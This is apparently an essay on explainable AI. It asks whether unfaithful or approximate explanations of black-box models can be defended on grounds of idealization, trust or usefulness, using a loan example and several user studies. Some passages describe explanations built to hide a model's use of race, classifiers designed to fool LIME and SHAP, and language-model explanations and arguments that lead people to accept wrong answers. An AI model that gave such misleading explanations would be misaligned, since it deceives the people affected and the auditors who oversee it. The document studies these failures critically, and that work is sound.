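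Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. In his account, someone understands why something happened if they accept an explanation of it and can use the information it contains about causal patterns. A causal pattern is a regularity in what happens when someone changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Understanding comes in degrees, so a student who learns Newton's physics understands something about why objects fall, even though the theory is strictly false. His main argument is that scientists get understanding from idealizations, which are deliberate distortions in a model or theory.

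The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T (R is a constant). Physicists derive it by assuming that the molecules don't interact, which is false. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, compare the law with a more accurate equation, the virial expansion. For one mole of gas it is:

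PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

The term with B corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with C for groups of three, and so on. If V is large, these terms almost vanish and the ideal gas law remains. Carbon dioxide at room temperature has a B of about −0.12 litres. At ordinary atmospheric pressure, a mole takes up about 24 litres, so B/V is −0.005 and the ideal law is off by half a percent. Squeezing the gas into a twentieth of that space raises the error to about 10%. In the thin gas, the false assumption distorts only interactions that have practically no effect on the pressure, and it correctly indicates that physicists can ignore them.

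Fleisher's other example is about vampire bats, which share blood with bats that failed to feed. Biologists use a model in which bats repay favours to explain how this could evolve. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how real bats evolve, and biologists leave them out because these effects would hide the pattern of repaid favours.

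Fleisher argues that LIME's linear models share three benefits with good idealizations. They are simple enough to follow. They show what made no important difference, for example by greying out parts of an image, which in one case revealed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They also focus on one pattern, the effect of small changes to the input, which are the easiest changes for an applicant to make.

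The focusing defence can excuse far more omissions than the flagging defence. The job rule leaves out debt and credit history. For people without a job, these facts make no difference to the loan model, so it is right to leave them out, just as it is right to leave interactions out of the gas law when the gas is thin. For people with a job, they can decide the outcome, and the bank's only defence would be that it wanted to focus on jobs. That defence could excuse almost any omission. Fleisher does say that the three benefits are only evidence of a good idealization, and that an explanation must also predict well. He concedes that many current explanations may not meet this standard, because LIME and SHAP (a method that divides the credit for an output among the input features) often disagree about which features matter. He concludes only that nothing rules out such explanations in principle.

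Flagging also requires an audience that recognises the falsehood. A physicist knows that real molecules interact, but a customer looking at a bar chart of important features has no reason to suspect that some features have been left out to simplify it. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) had already compared explanations with scientific models and warned that people can rely on an approximation only if they know where it is accurate, where it fails, and where nobody has checked.

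### Sullivan's test for idealizations

In *SIDEs* (short for "separating idealizations from deceptive explanations"), Sullivan (2024) agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is no objection to an explanation, but thinks he doesn't show that any particular method succeeds. Her example of a failed idealization is a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. By her account, the model assumed, to reduce computation, that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while it let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later had to remove the distortion. The assumption was no more blatantly false than those of the ideal gas law, but the distance road pollution travels greatly affects each source's share of the total.

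Sullivan's framework asks about five features of an explanation. The last column applies them to the bank's job rule.

| Feature | Question | The job rule |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the explanation for? | To tell applicants why the model approved or refused them |
| Practice | What kind of idealization is it, and what justifies it? | Leaving out facts that make no difference |
| Ideals | Which values govern that practice? | Simplicity, and isolating what does make a difference |
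| Rules | What test shows that the explanation meets those ideals? | Whether the decision stays the same without the omitted facts |
| User-facing explanation | Do people understand its purpose and limits? | Whether applicants know that the rule has exceptions |

An idealization fails if it falls short on any of these or if they don't fit together. As a working assumption, Sullivan takes explanation methods to practise minimalist idealization, the kind in the gas example, which distorts only what makes no difference. She then offers three possible rules for testing them:

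- *Map* requires the explanation to give the same output as the black box for every input.
- *Elimination* requires the black box's decision to stay the same after someone removes any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
- *Prob* relaxes either rule by requiring it to hold only with some minimum probability.

The choice matters in the loan example, where the job rule fails *map* because of one row. For *elimination*, suppose that removing a fact means letting it take either value. The job rule then passes for the four kinds of applicant without a job and fails for the four with one. For example, it correctly predicts approval for an applicant with a job, no debt and a long history, but her job alone isn't a sufficient reason, since the model would refuse her if she had debt and a short history. The job rule gives the right output for seven kinds of applicant but a sufficient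 reason for only four. The no-debt rule has the same fidelity but passes *elimination* for six. An abductive explanation always passes *elimination*, because it contains enough facts to determine the decision.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail. In one test from 2019, even the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. She doubts that even 80% agreement is enough to show what made the difference to a decision, though it might be enough for finding bugs. Other researchers deliberately built classifiers whose most important feature LIME and SHAP failed to reveal. This shows that the methods can fail *elimination* badly, but not how often they fail it on models not designed to fool them. Sullivan calls her analysis qualitative, and she knew of no experiment that tested *elimination* directly.

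Counterfactual explanations describe a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Their supporters say these explanations can't be false, because the changed input can be tested on the black box. Sullivan replies that the method still has to select which changes to report. For example, a counterfactual that mentions only debt would be true but would leave out credit history, as the no-debt rule does.

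Sullivan thinks a larger problem is that developers use counterfactuals both to explain decisions and to advise people on how to change them. If race or sex made the biggest difference to a decision, an honest explanation has to mention it, but useful advice can't, because the person can't act on it. Advice also has to account for how one change affects other things, whereas an explanation of the model can leave these effects out if the model does. Most methods for giving advice don't attempt to model these effects, and researchers often evaluate the methods by whether users understand the model. Sullivan would allow advice that leaves out the main reason for a decision, as long as the person knows that it is advice and not an explanation.

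As one remedy, she considers using several imperfect explanations together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. For instance, an attack designed to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP. But nobody has a good rule for combining explanations that conflict, and seeing several at once may overwhelm anyone who isn't an engineer.

### Which parts give the understanding

Philosophers disagree about how false an account can be and still give understanding. Páez (2020) explains in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that moderate factivists require only the central claims of an account to be true. The philosopher Catherine Elgin drops even this requirement and calls good idealizations "felicitous falsehoods". The central claim of the job rule is that having a job decides the outcome. This is true for people without a job but false for people with one, so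 a moderate factivist would say that the rule gives understanding only to the first group. Elgin would ask whether the rule is true enough for its purpose, which leads back to Sullivan's first question.

Sullivan and Khalifa argue that the false parts of an idealization contribute only convenience. In the ideal gas law, the false assumption that molecules don't interact makes the calculation easier and draws attention to which factors are irrelevant, but a physicist could learn the same facts from the virial expansion with more effort. The assumption also leads to true conclusions only where the virial expansion agrees with it. In a dense gas, it would wrongly imply that interactions don't matter. Sullivan and Khalifa conclude that any understanding the law gives comes from the parts that are approximately true.

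Sullivan and Khalifa answer the objection that drawing attention to something itself contributes to understanding. In their deliberately silly example, some people realise that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by imagining that gas particles are conscious beings who have banished him. The story helps these people reach a truth without being a source of knowledge. Sullivan and Khalifa claim only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think falsehoods do more.

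On their view, the bank's customers learn something from the job rule because people without a job really are refused and most people with one really are approved. The rule's false part lets the bank explain its decisions in fewer words. The view fits a large neural network less well. A physicist can work through the virial expansion, but nobody can follow the network itself, which is the accurate alternative to a surrogate. If people can reach a truth only through a simplification, the simplification seems to provide more than "convenience". Even then, they come to understand the truth rather than the falsehood, so it is still worth finding out which parts of an explanation are true.

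Páez's account of surrogates starts from what people can do with them. He discusses surrogates simple enough for non-experts, such as short rule lists and small decision trees, and calls them toy surrogate models. He denies that they are either of the usual kinds of idealization, temporary or minimalist. Scientists remove temporary idealizations once they have enough computing power, but a surrogate with all its missing detail restored would be the black box again. Minimalist idealizations have to capture what makes a difference, and Páez argues that surrogates can't do this because many equally accurate ones highlight different features. The loan example counts against this second argument. The job rule and the no-debt rule are equally accurate and differ over debt, but in the model itself debt does matter for someone with a job and a short history. Their equal accuracy therefore shows only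 that accuracy is the wrong way to choose between them.

On Páez's positive view, a toy surrogate is a tool, and people understand a model to the extent that they can use it and correctly answer questions about what would happen if things were different. This standard is stricter than it sounds. The loan table contains twelve pairs of applicants who differ in a single fact. The job rule gets only one row of the table wrong, but that row appears in three of the pairs, so someone who uses the rule to judge whether the model treats each pair differently gets nine of the twelve right, or 75%.

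Páez sets two conditions for a toy surrogate: it must approximate the model reasonably well, and user tests must show that people can understand it. In one of his examples, a decision tree imitates a random forest that predicts diabetes. People using the tree correctly answered more questions about high-risk groups than people using a list of rules. This is good evidence that they could read the tree, but the tree's fidelity determines whether what they learned was true of the random forest. His other two examples, the bail checklist and a decision list for predicting strokes, were trained on real outcomes instead of a black box's outputs. People could use either in place of a black box, so these examples support Rudin at least as much as Páez.

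### Understanding the model and understanding the world

Scientists and doctors often want an explanation to teach them about a disease or a physical process, not only about the model that predicts it. Oh and Jin argue that even a perfect explanation of the model can't do this by itself. In their account, the model approximates a phenomenon and the explanation approximates the model. Reliability tests check whether the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness tests check whether the explanation matches the model. Neither checks whether the model reaches its predictions by the same process that produces the actual outcomes.

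In the chest X-ray study, the explanations faithfully highlighted both the lungs and the markers on the image, but did not show that only the lungs were related to the infection. People could infer this from how the hospitals had collected the images, and tests at new hospitals confirmed it.

More testing doesn't always help. Suppose that sick patients lie in a different position from healthy ones at every hospital. A network that recognises the position would make the same predictions as one that recognises the disease, and testing at more hospitals wouldn't distinguish them. Someone would have to find or create an exception, such as a ward that positions every patient the same way, and would need to know something about the disease to do so. Even a model that predicts every possible case correctly may work differently from the thing it predicts, just as the points scheme and the written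 loan rule work differently but agree about every applicant.

Oh and Jin conclude that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest how the world might work but can't establish that it works that way. Such a suggestion deserves attention only if other evidence or an established theory supports it, or if someone can test it.

This problem doesn't affect the bank's customers, who want to know about the bank's model. It applies to readable models as well as black boxes, since the three-rule model of re-arrest doesn't show that youth causes crime. It also limits what greater fidelity can achieve, because a doctor who wants to know what causes a disease needs an experiment, however faithful the explanation is. If the doctor is going to run the experiment anyway, a rough explanation may be enough to suggest what to test.

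### When the idealization defence works

The defence can justify giving a particular explanation to particular people for a stated purpose, but it can't justify a method such as LIME in general, because the method may distort something irrelevant in one case and something decisive in another.

An explanation's omissions and distortions must not change the answers that people will rely on. Fleisher compares researchers who explain AI to scientists who can know nature only through imperfect models, but the researchers can usually experiment more freely. An analyst can run a black box on almost any input, change the facts that the explanation ignores, and see whether the decision changes, whereas a biologist can't rerun the evolution of bats. Analysts with this access have little excuse for not checking. Outsiders studying a secret commercial program such as COMPAS often can't check, so they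 have less reason to believe an idealized account of it.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that people who receive an explanation must also know its limits. A person harmed by a decision needs more than a useful simplification. Fleisher himself holds that a bank fails to respect a person's right to an explanation if it says it refused a loan because of low income when that was not the real reason. An idealization that helps an engineer understand the loan model in general may be unacceptable as an answer to a rejected applicant.

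The bank could often avoid a falsehood by replacing the job rule with "we refuse people without a job and approve people who have a job and no debt; if you have both a job and debt, ask us". This rule is true for six of the eight kinds of applicant and makes clear that it doesn't cover the other two. A false explanation is easier to defend when the exceptions are too many or too irregular to list, as they are for a large neural network.

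## Trust as a reason to accept an approximation

A bank that publishes the rule "approve if job" may care more about getting customers to trust its model than about teaching them how it works. Developers often give this reason for preferring simple explanations. Trust could justify even an approximation that adds little to anyone's understanding, but only if the trust is worth having.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

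According to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020), a person trusts an AI model if she believes it can do a particular thing, called a contract, and accepts that she may be worse off if it doesn't. A loan officer might trust the bank's model to predict who will repay, but not to treat men and women alike. The paper adds that asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task doesn't measure trust, because nothing bad happens to them if the model fails.

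Trustworthiness is a property of the model, which is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Reliance is behaviour. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician accepting a medical system's predictions. (Jacovi and colleagues use "reliance" differently, for trust in objects such as stools, which people don't credit with intentions.) A loan officer whose employer makes her follow the model relies on it even if she doesn't trust it. A customer can also trust a model that isn't trustworthy.

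Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. This could be tested by changing how well the model keeps the contract and seeing whether people's trust changes. For example, someone might trust a system because its interface looks professional. She will often be right, because well-funded companies tend to build both good interfaces and good models. But her trust would stay the same if the model got worse, so it is unwarranted even when the model is good. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, and Jacovi and colleagues think people need it for any imperfect model.

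### The argument from trust

The case for accepting an approximation runs as follows:

1. People won't use a system they don't trust.
2. An explanation they can understand makes them trust it more.
3. Making an explanation understandable often costs some fidelity.
4. It is therefore worth giving up some fidelity so that people will use the system.

Some evidence supports the second premise. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people who mark brief arousals in sleep recordings rated their trust in an AI system at an average of 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them. They rated their trust in their own manual scoring at 8.4. At least one participant's trust in the AI seemed misplaced, since this person performed poorly with it.

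The conclusion doesn't follow unless the trust is warranted. If the bank's model is bad at predicting who will repay, persuading more people to rely on it does harm. Even if the model is good, an explanation that would make people trust a bad model just as much doesn't protect them if the model later gets worse.

The job rule often fails this test. Suppose the bank changes its model to refuse everyone who has a job and debt, whatever their credit history. The job rule is now wrong about two of the eight kinds of applicant instead of one. But the bank can keep publishing it, and customers who trust the bank to treat people with debt leniently will continue to do so. Moore and Paris ruled out explanations written in advance for much the same reason.

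The same rule can support an investor's warranted trust in a different claim, that the bank never lends to people without a job. The rule is exactly right about this, because it agrees with the model on all four kinds of applicant without a job. Her trust is warranted if the bank checks this agreement whenever it changes the model and withdraws the rule if the check fails. Fitting a new rule each time wouldn't be enough, because if the model began approving one of those four kinds of applicant, "approve if job" would still do at least as well as any other single-fact rule.

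So for trust to be warranted, an explanation must be faithful about whatever the person is trusting the model to do, but it can be wrong about other things. In a similar account by Jacovi and colleagues, people gain "intrinsic" trust when they understand the model's true reasoning and find that it matches their idea of good reasoning. The explanation can be coarse as long as it covers what those people care about, such as whether the number of commas in a text influences the model.

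### Random highlights and offensive tweets

Researchers have rarely tested how a loss of fidelity affects trust. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues reviewed 21 comparative user studies in *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) and found only two that varied an explanation's fidelity.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, recruited 327 people online, 286 of whom gave valid answers. Each participant played a social media administrator and judged whether 15 tweets were offensive. They then judged the same tweets again with a classifier's verdict beside each one. Depending on the group, the classifier was right about 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some groups saw only the verdict. The others also saw about four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that had most influenced the classifier or words chosen at random.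 To check fidelity, Papenmeier and colleagues deleted all but the highlighted words and ran the classifier again. It gave the same verdict at least 97% of the time from the influential words, but only 72% to 77% of the time from the random ones.

The table gives each group's average score on a 19-item trust questionnaire.

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Influential words | Random words |
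|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Random highlights reduced trust in the 76% classifier, and both kinds of highlights reduced trust in the 97% classifier. No explanation raised trust in any classifier, which is evidence against the second premise, at least for explanations as minimal as these. The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did. Participants could judge for themselves whether a tweet was offensive, so their trust varied with the classifier's accuracy, as warranted trust should. A loan applicant usually cannot check the bank's model this way.

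Participants who saw faithful highlights reported less trust than those who saw no explanation, but they adopted the classifier's mistakes more often. When the 97% classifier was wrong about a tweet that a participant had first judged correctly, participants switched to the wrong answer 6% of the time with no explanation, 17% with random highlights and 36% with faithful ones. These percentages are uncertain, because a classifier this accurate gave each person at most about one chance to make such a switch. Still, they are a reason to doubt the first premise, that people's use of a system depends on how much they trust it.

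The experiment provides little evidence about approximations like the job rule, because random highlights look like nonsense, while "approve if job" looks like a sensible lending policy. Papenmeier and colleagues left open whether people would accept an explanation that looked meaningful but was unfaithful.

### Explanations that left out race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested explanations of that kind. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to help judges decide on bail. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model from if-then rules that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates. They also built three explanations, each a different set of rules that imitated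 the model's predictions.

Of these students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | used | not used | 100% | 9.1% |
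| Explanation A | not used | not used | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation B | used | used | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation C | not used | used | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so one answer could change a percentage by about ten points, but the gap between 10% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. Explanations B and C had almost the same fidelity, as measured by agreement with the model, but they led students to opposite decisions. Students who saw A or C were willing to deploy a model they would probably have rejected if they had seen its rules, even though Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations.

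An explanation can leave out race and still agree with the model because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the agreement can be perfect. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone from one ethnic group and accepts everyone else, and the members of that group all live in a district where nobody else lives. The rule "refuse people from that district" matches the model's decision for every applicant but doesn't mention ethnicity.

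A second theorem covers imperfect correlations. Let e be how often the model disagrees with its best readable explanation. Let r be how often it disagrees with the best imitation that doesn't use the forbidden facts, and let a be the extra error from making that imitation readable. Then there is a readable explanation that omits the forbidden facts and disagrees with the model at most e + 2r + a of the time. If e and r are both 1% and a is 0.5%, the bound is 3.5%, so a regulator who required 95% agreement would accept the misleading explanation.

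To find the problem, an analyst has to run the model on hypothetical applicants. If the analyst changes an applicant's ethnic group but not their district, the model's decision changes but the district rule's decision doesn't. A fidelity score calculated from real applicants can't reveal this, because no real applicant has that combination of ethnic group and district. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried a related remedy with the six remaining students, who could ask for explanations organised by race or gender, and only one of them would have deployed the model.

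Lakkaraju and Bastani designed explanations A and C to mislead, so their experiment shows that such explanations are possible but not how common they are. A developer could still produce one unintentionally. If she scored the three explanations by adding their agreement with the model to the share of users who trusted the model, she would choose C, the most misleading.

Explanation B shows that an approximation can also lead people to the right attitude. It was wrong about 1.1% of defendants and included two facts that the model did not use, but it correctly showed that the model used race and gender. Students who saw it distrusted the model about as much as those who saw the model's own rules.

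### Empty explanations and fluent ones

Both experiments date from 2019, before explanations written by language models were common. Researchers have since tested such explanations, as well as "placebic" ones, which have the form of a reason but contain no useful information. The term comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer and others, who found in 1978 that people granted a small request about as readily for an empty reason as for a real one. When the request took more effort to grant, they paid attention to the reason.

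*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an experiment by Eiband and others in which placebic explanations raised the perceived trustworthiness of a system for recommending healthy choices as much as real explanations did. In the paper's own experiment with 189 people, participants were as satisfied with placebic explanations as with informative ones but learned less from them. In another experiment the paper cites, however, empty explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had written them.

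*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also reports conflicting results, with incorrect explanations raising trust in some studies and nonsensical ones reducing it in others. This may be because people lose trust only when they can see that an explanation is wrong. But the studies that directly varied correctness compared methods that also differed in appearance and complexity, so they can't isolate the effect of correctness.

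Language models make bad explanations harder to spot because they write fluently even when they are wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) divided 125 high-school graduates into five groups of 25 and gave them exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were mostly too hard for them. Each person saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they correctly judged right or wrong.

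| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are right. The figures support a weaker claim, because both made people accept more right answers but barely changed their acceptance of wrong ones. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of a few points, including the apparent advantage of showing arguments on both sides, could easily be chance.

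In Palod and colleagues' study, a different language model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had finished, so they did not record how R1 reached its answers. In 83.0% of cases, people still said that these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own written reasoning. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sharma and others (2024), in which people who saw one response at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones.

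People also don't always put more trust in the better answer, according to an experiment in *Trust Me on This* (2026). Participants compared pairs of answers from systems that look up documents before responding. Naming the sources raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions.

None of these recent experiments varies an explanation's fidelity while keeping it equally fluent and easy to understand. That comparison would test the argument from trust most directly. The existing results suggest that approximate explanations can produce trust if they look sensible, but that unfaithful or empty ones can often produce just as much. If so, people are responding to how the explanation reads, and their trust is unwarranted.

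### Track records and audits

A defender of approximations can reply that people have other good reasons to trust a system. Patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses even if they can't follow her reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues call this "extrinsic" trust and describe three sources of it: expert opinion, the system's record in use, and tests on selected cases. If customers trust the bank's model because an auditor has approved it, the explanation doesn't need to justify their trust and can be rougher.

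A model's track record can warrant trust without a faithful explanation, but the record has to come from cases like those the person now faces, and it has to measure the right thing. The bail model in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment predicted outcomes correctly for 83% of defendants in the test data, but no one could tell from that figure that the model used race.

People also need to know what the record is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed science and reasoning questions with an assistant based on GPT-4.5. In the third experiment, with 420 participants, the assistant argued for the right answer to either all or none of the first four questions. It then argued for a wrong answer to a fifth question, which the students had earlier answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. Half of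 the students learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how often students who talked with the assistant gave up their correct answer to the fifth question.

| | Assistant had been right | Assistant had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

This is close to the test of warranted trust that Jacovi and colleagues propose, although Jones and colleagues measured reliance rather than trust. The assistant's accuracy strongly affected how often students followed it if they learned the correct answers, but made no significant difference if they did not learn them (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). Even a known record was an imperfect guide, since students who had seen the assistant get four questions right were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong.

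Most people affected by a model are like the students who got no feedback. An applicant refused a loan never finds out whether she would have repaid it. She has to depend on someone who can collect outcomes and run tests, such as a regulator. Fidelity still matters, but mainly to the regulator, who needs a faithful explanation if unable to test the model directly.

An audit of the model also doesn't cover the bank's explanation of it. An applicant with a job, debt and a short credit history who reads "approve if job" trusts that the bank has told her how it decides. If the bank then refuses her, it breaks that trust, however well its model did in the audit. An auditor could check the explanation too and require the bank to publish its exceptions.

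The explanation may still influence people even when a good record is available. In the same experiment, students who received only a one-line message claiming that a particular answer was correct gave up their own correct answer 17% of the time, compared with 42% for students who had a conversation with the assistant. The assistant's arguments therefore added to its influence, even though the answer it argued for was always wrong. A simple, sensible-sounding rule might likewise make customers trust the bank more than its audit justifies. If the audit already gives customers good reason to trust the model, the bank doesn't need a partly false rule to win their trust and would have to defend the rule on other grounds, such as ease of use.

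## Usefulness as a reason to accept an approximation

The bank might defend "approve if job" as easy to use, but whether that makes the rule useful depends on what people want to do with it. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) describes a company whose AI system ranks job applicants. A rejected applicant may want to know why her application failed. The hiring manager may need to know how the system uses information about applicants in general, and a developer who wants to improve the system needs to know how the code works. An explanation that suits one of them may be useless to the others.

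### Measured and felt usefulness

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines usefulness relative to a task. A task consists of the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, and a score for each combination of the two. In the paper's example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The score is 1 for a biopsy on a patient with the disease, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy patient, and something in between for no biopsy. An explanation's usefulness, which can be negative, is the average score of people who have it minus the average score of people who have the same information, including the model's output, but not the explanation.

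Guo and colleagues also prove that a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from an explanation. The explanation depends only on the input and the model's output, so it adds no information for someone who has both and knows how they relate to the patient's true state. Explanations can therefore help only people who can't work this out themselves, which is a reason to keep them simple. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment by Narayanan and others in which larger explanations made 100 participants slower and less satisfied.

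Each task has its own measure of success. Debugging succeeds if the developer ends up with a better model, and decision support succeeds if people make better decisions with the model's help. A person who contests a decision or tries to change it succeeds if she gets an error corrected or a different result. An audit succeeds if it finds the model's faults.

People's own ratings are a poor substitute for these measures. In an experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020), participants judged whether beer reviews were positive, with advice from an AI. When the advice came with phrases highlighted by a person, 70% said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, but their judgements were no more accurate.

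### The argument from usefulness

The case for accepting an approximation because it is useful runs as follows:

1. A person wants an explanation for a particular task.
2. Success at that task depends on only some facts about the model.
3. The approximation gets those facts right.
4. Its errors about other facts therefore don't matter.

Sometimes all three premises are true. Suppose an adviser at a job centre wants to know whether clients without a job should apply to the bank. The job rule's one error concerns someone who has a job, so it doesn't affect these clients. The full rule would take longer to read and lead to the same advice.

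The first premise is weaker than it looks because people reuse explanations. If one of the clients finds a job and asks again, the adviser will probably consult the same rule, since it has never failed her. But if that client has debt and a short credit history, the bank will refuse the client anyway. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) compares such explanations to pointing north when a driver asks the way, which is good enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back. The bank could have told the adviser "we refuse everyone without a job", which is just as short, serves her task equally well, and is never false. When a task depends on only a few facts, a true statement of those facts is often available, and then usefulness is no reason to prefer a broader statement that is partly false.

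The second premise is a problem for an auditor looking for unknown faults. Unlike an auditor with a narrow question, such as whether the model uses race, she doesn't know which facts matter, so she can't tell which errors in an explanation are harmless. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report that a group of researchers who met to plan better experiments put fidelity and coverage among the most important measures for auditing, and considered joint human-AI performance irrelevant to it. Errors do less harm in debugging, because a developer can test each suspicion on the model. A false lead wastes some of her time, but she may fail to fix a fault that the explanation conceals.

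The third premise can be checked only against the model, which the bank can do but the adviser can't. Someone who can run the model can also often skip the approximation and use the model itself to answer her question. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with a curve that gives a person's score for each value of a single input, where the person wants a score of −10 or less. They fit straight lines to the curve around the person's current position, using regions of different widths. One line describes the curve exactly at that position but predicts a score of −10 at an input of −2.5, where the real score is 91.5. Another predicts −10 close to a peak of the curve, and two more imply that no change would make any difference. A search of the curve itself finds that an input of 2.15 would work.

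They chose the curve to make this point, so it doesn't show how often local approximations fail.

### What the refused applicant needs

The applicant with a job, debt and a short credit history wants to know how to get a loan. She could pay off her debt or wait until her history is longer. The table shows what different explanations imply about her options, with errors in bold.

| Explanation | As she is now | Without the debt | With a long history |
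|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | refuse | approve | approve |
| Job rule | **approve** | approve | approve |
| No-debt rule | refuse | approve | **refuse** |
| "With a longer credit history, you would have been approved" | refuse | no answer | approve |

Each rule makes one error among the cases that matter to her, as it does across all eight kinds of applicant, so restricting the fidelity score to those cases still doesn't distinguish the two rules. The job rule gives her no reason to change anything. The no-debt rule's error is harmless if she has the money to pay off her debt, but she may miss out on the loan because of it if all she can do is wait. Whether the approximation preserves the facts she needs therefore depends on her savings as well as on the model.

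### Counterfactual explanations

The last explanation in the table is a counterfactual, and it makes no errors. Wachter and colleagues proposed such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. Their method searches for an altered input x′ that makes this sum small:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input, y′ is the output the person wants, and d is the distance between the altered input and her real one, x. The method increases λ until the model's output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. This favours changing only a few features.

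A counterfactual found this way is true of the model but may still be useless. Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test scores. With a distance that ignored the features' different scales, one student would get an average prediction if their earlier grade average were 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the researchers' preferred distance, the same student would get it with a test score of 34.9 instead of 18.3.

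The counterfactual about credit history describes only two of the eight kinds of applicant, the one she is and the one she would be with a long history. It is correct about both but leaves out the other six, so its fidelity is low only if fidelity includes completeness, as it does in Markus and colleagues' definition.

The choice of definition affects what the example shows. Someone who relies on the job rule believes something false about the bank's model, while someone who relies on the counterfactual is only ignorant of most of it. Counterfactuals therefore show that usefulness can justify leaving out almost everything about a model, but not that it can justify saying something false.

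People can still draw false conclusions from a true counterfactual. The applicant might infer that the bank refuses everyone with a short credit history, although it approves those who have a job and no debt. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals. In her case, two would be enough: "You would have been approved with a longer credit history, or without your debt."

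A loan applicant may need the explanation that mentions debt even if she can't pay anything off. If she has no debt but the bank's records wrongly say she does, an explanation that mentions only her credit history would give her no reason to check them. The bank may also prefer that she doesn't check. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that whoever gives an explanation can choose one that discourages people from contesting a decision, and a bank could do this without saying anything false.

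Auditors have a similar problem. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for two Black students changed their race as well as their test scores, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. Those for three white students changed only the test scores, so an auditor who saw only these explanations would have found no sign of this dependence. Wachter and colleagues point out that although a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that race affected the decision, one that leaves race unchanged doesn't rule out an effect. They suggest using large-scale statistics to look for bias instead.

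### If the model changes before she acts

Building a longer credit history takes years. If the bank starts refusing everyone with debt while the applicant waits, following the counterfactual will no longer get her a loan, even though it was exactly true when she received it. Her circumstances may also change, for instance if she loses her job. A fidelity score calculated on the day of the decision does not account for either change.

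Wachter and colleagues suggest several remedies. The bank could keep a copy of the old model so that someone could later check whether the explanation had been true. This would help the applicant contest the original decision but wouldn't get her the loan. The bank could also keep using the old model for her, or promise in a contract to approve her if she meets the stated condition by a certain date.

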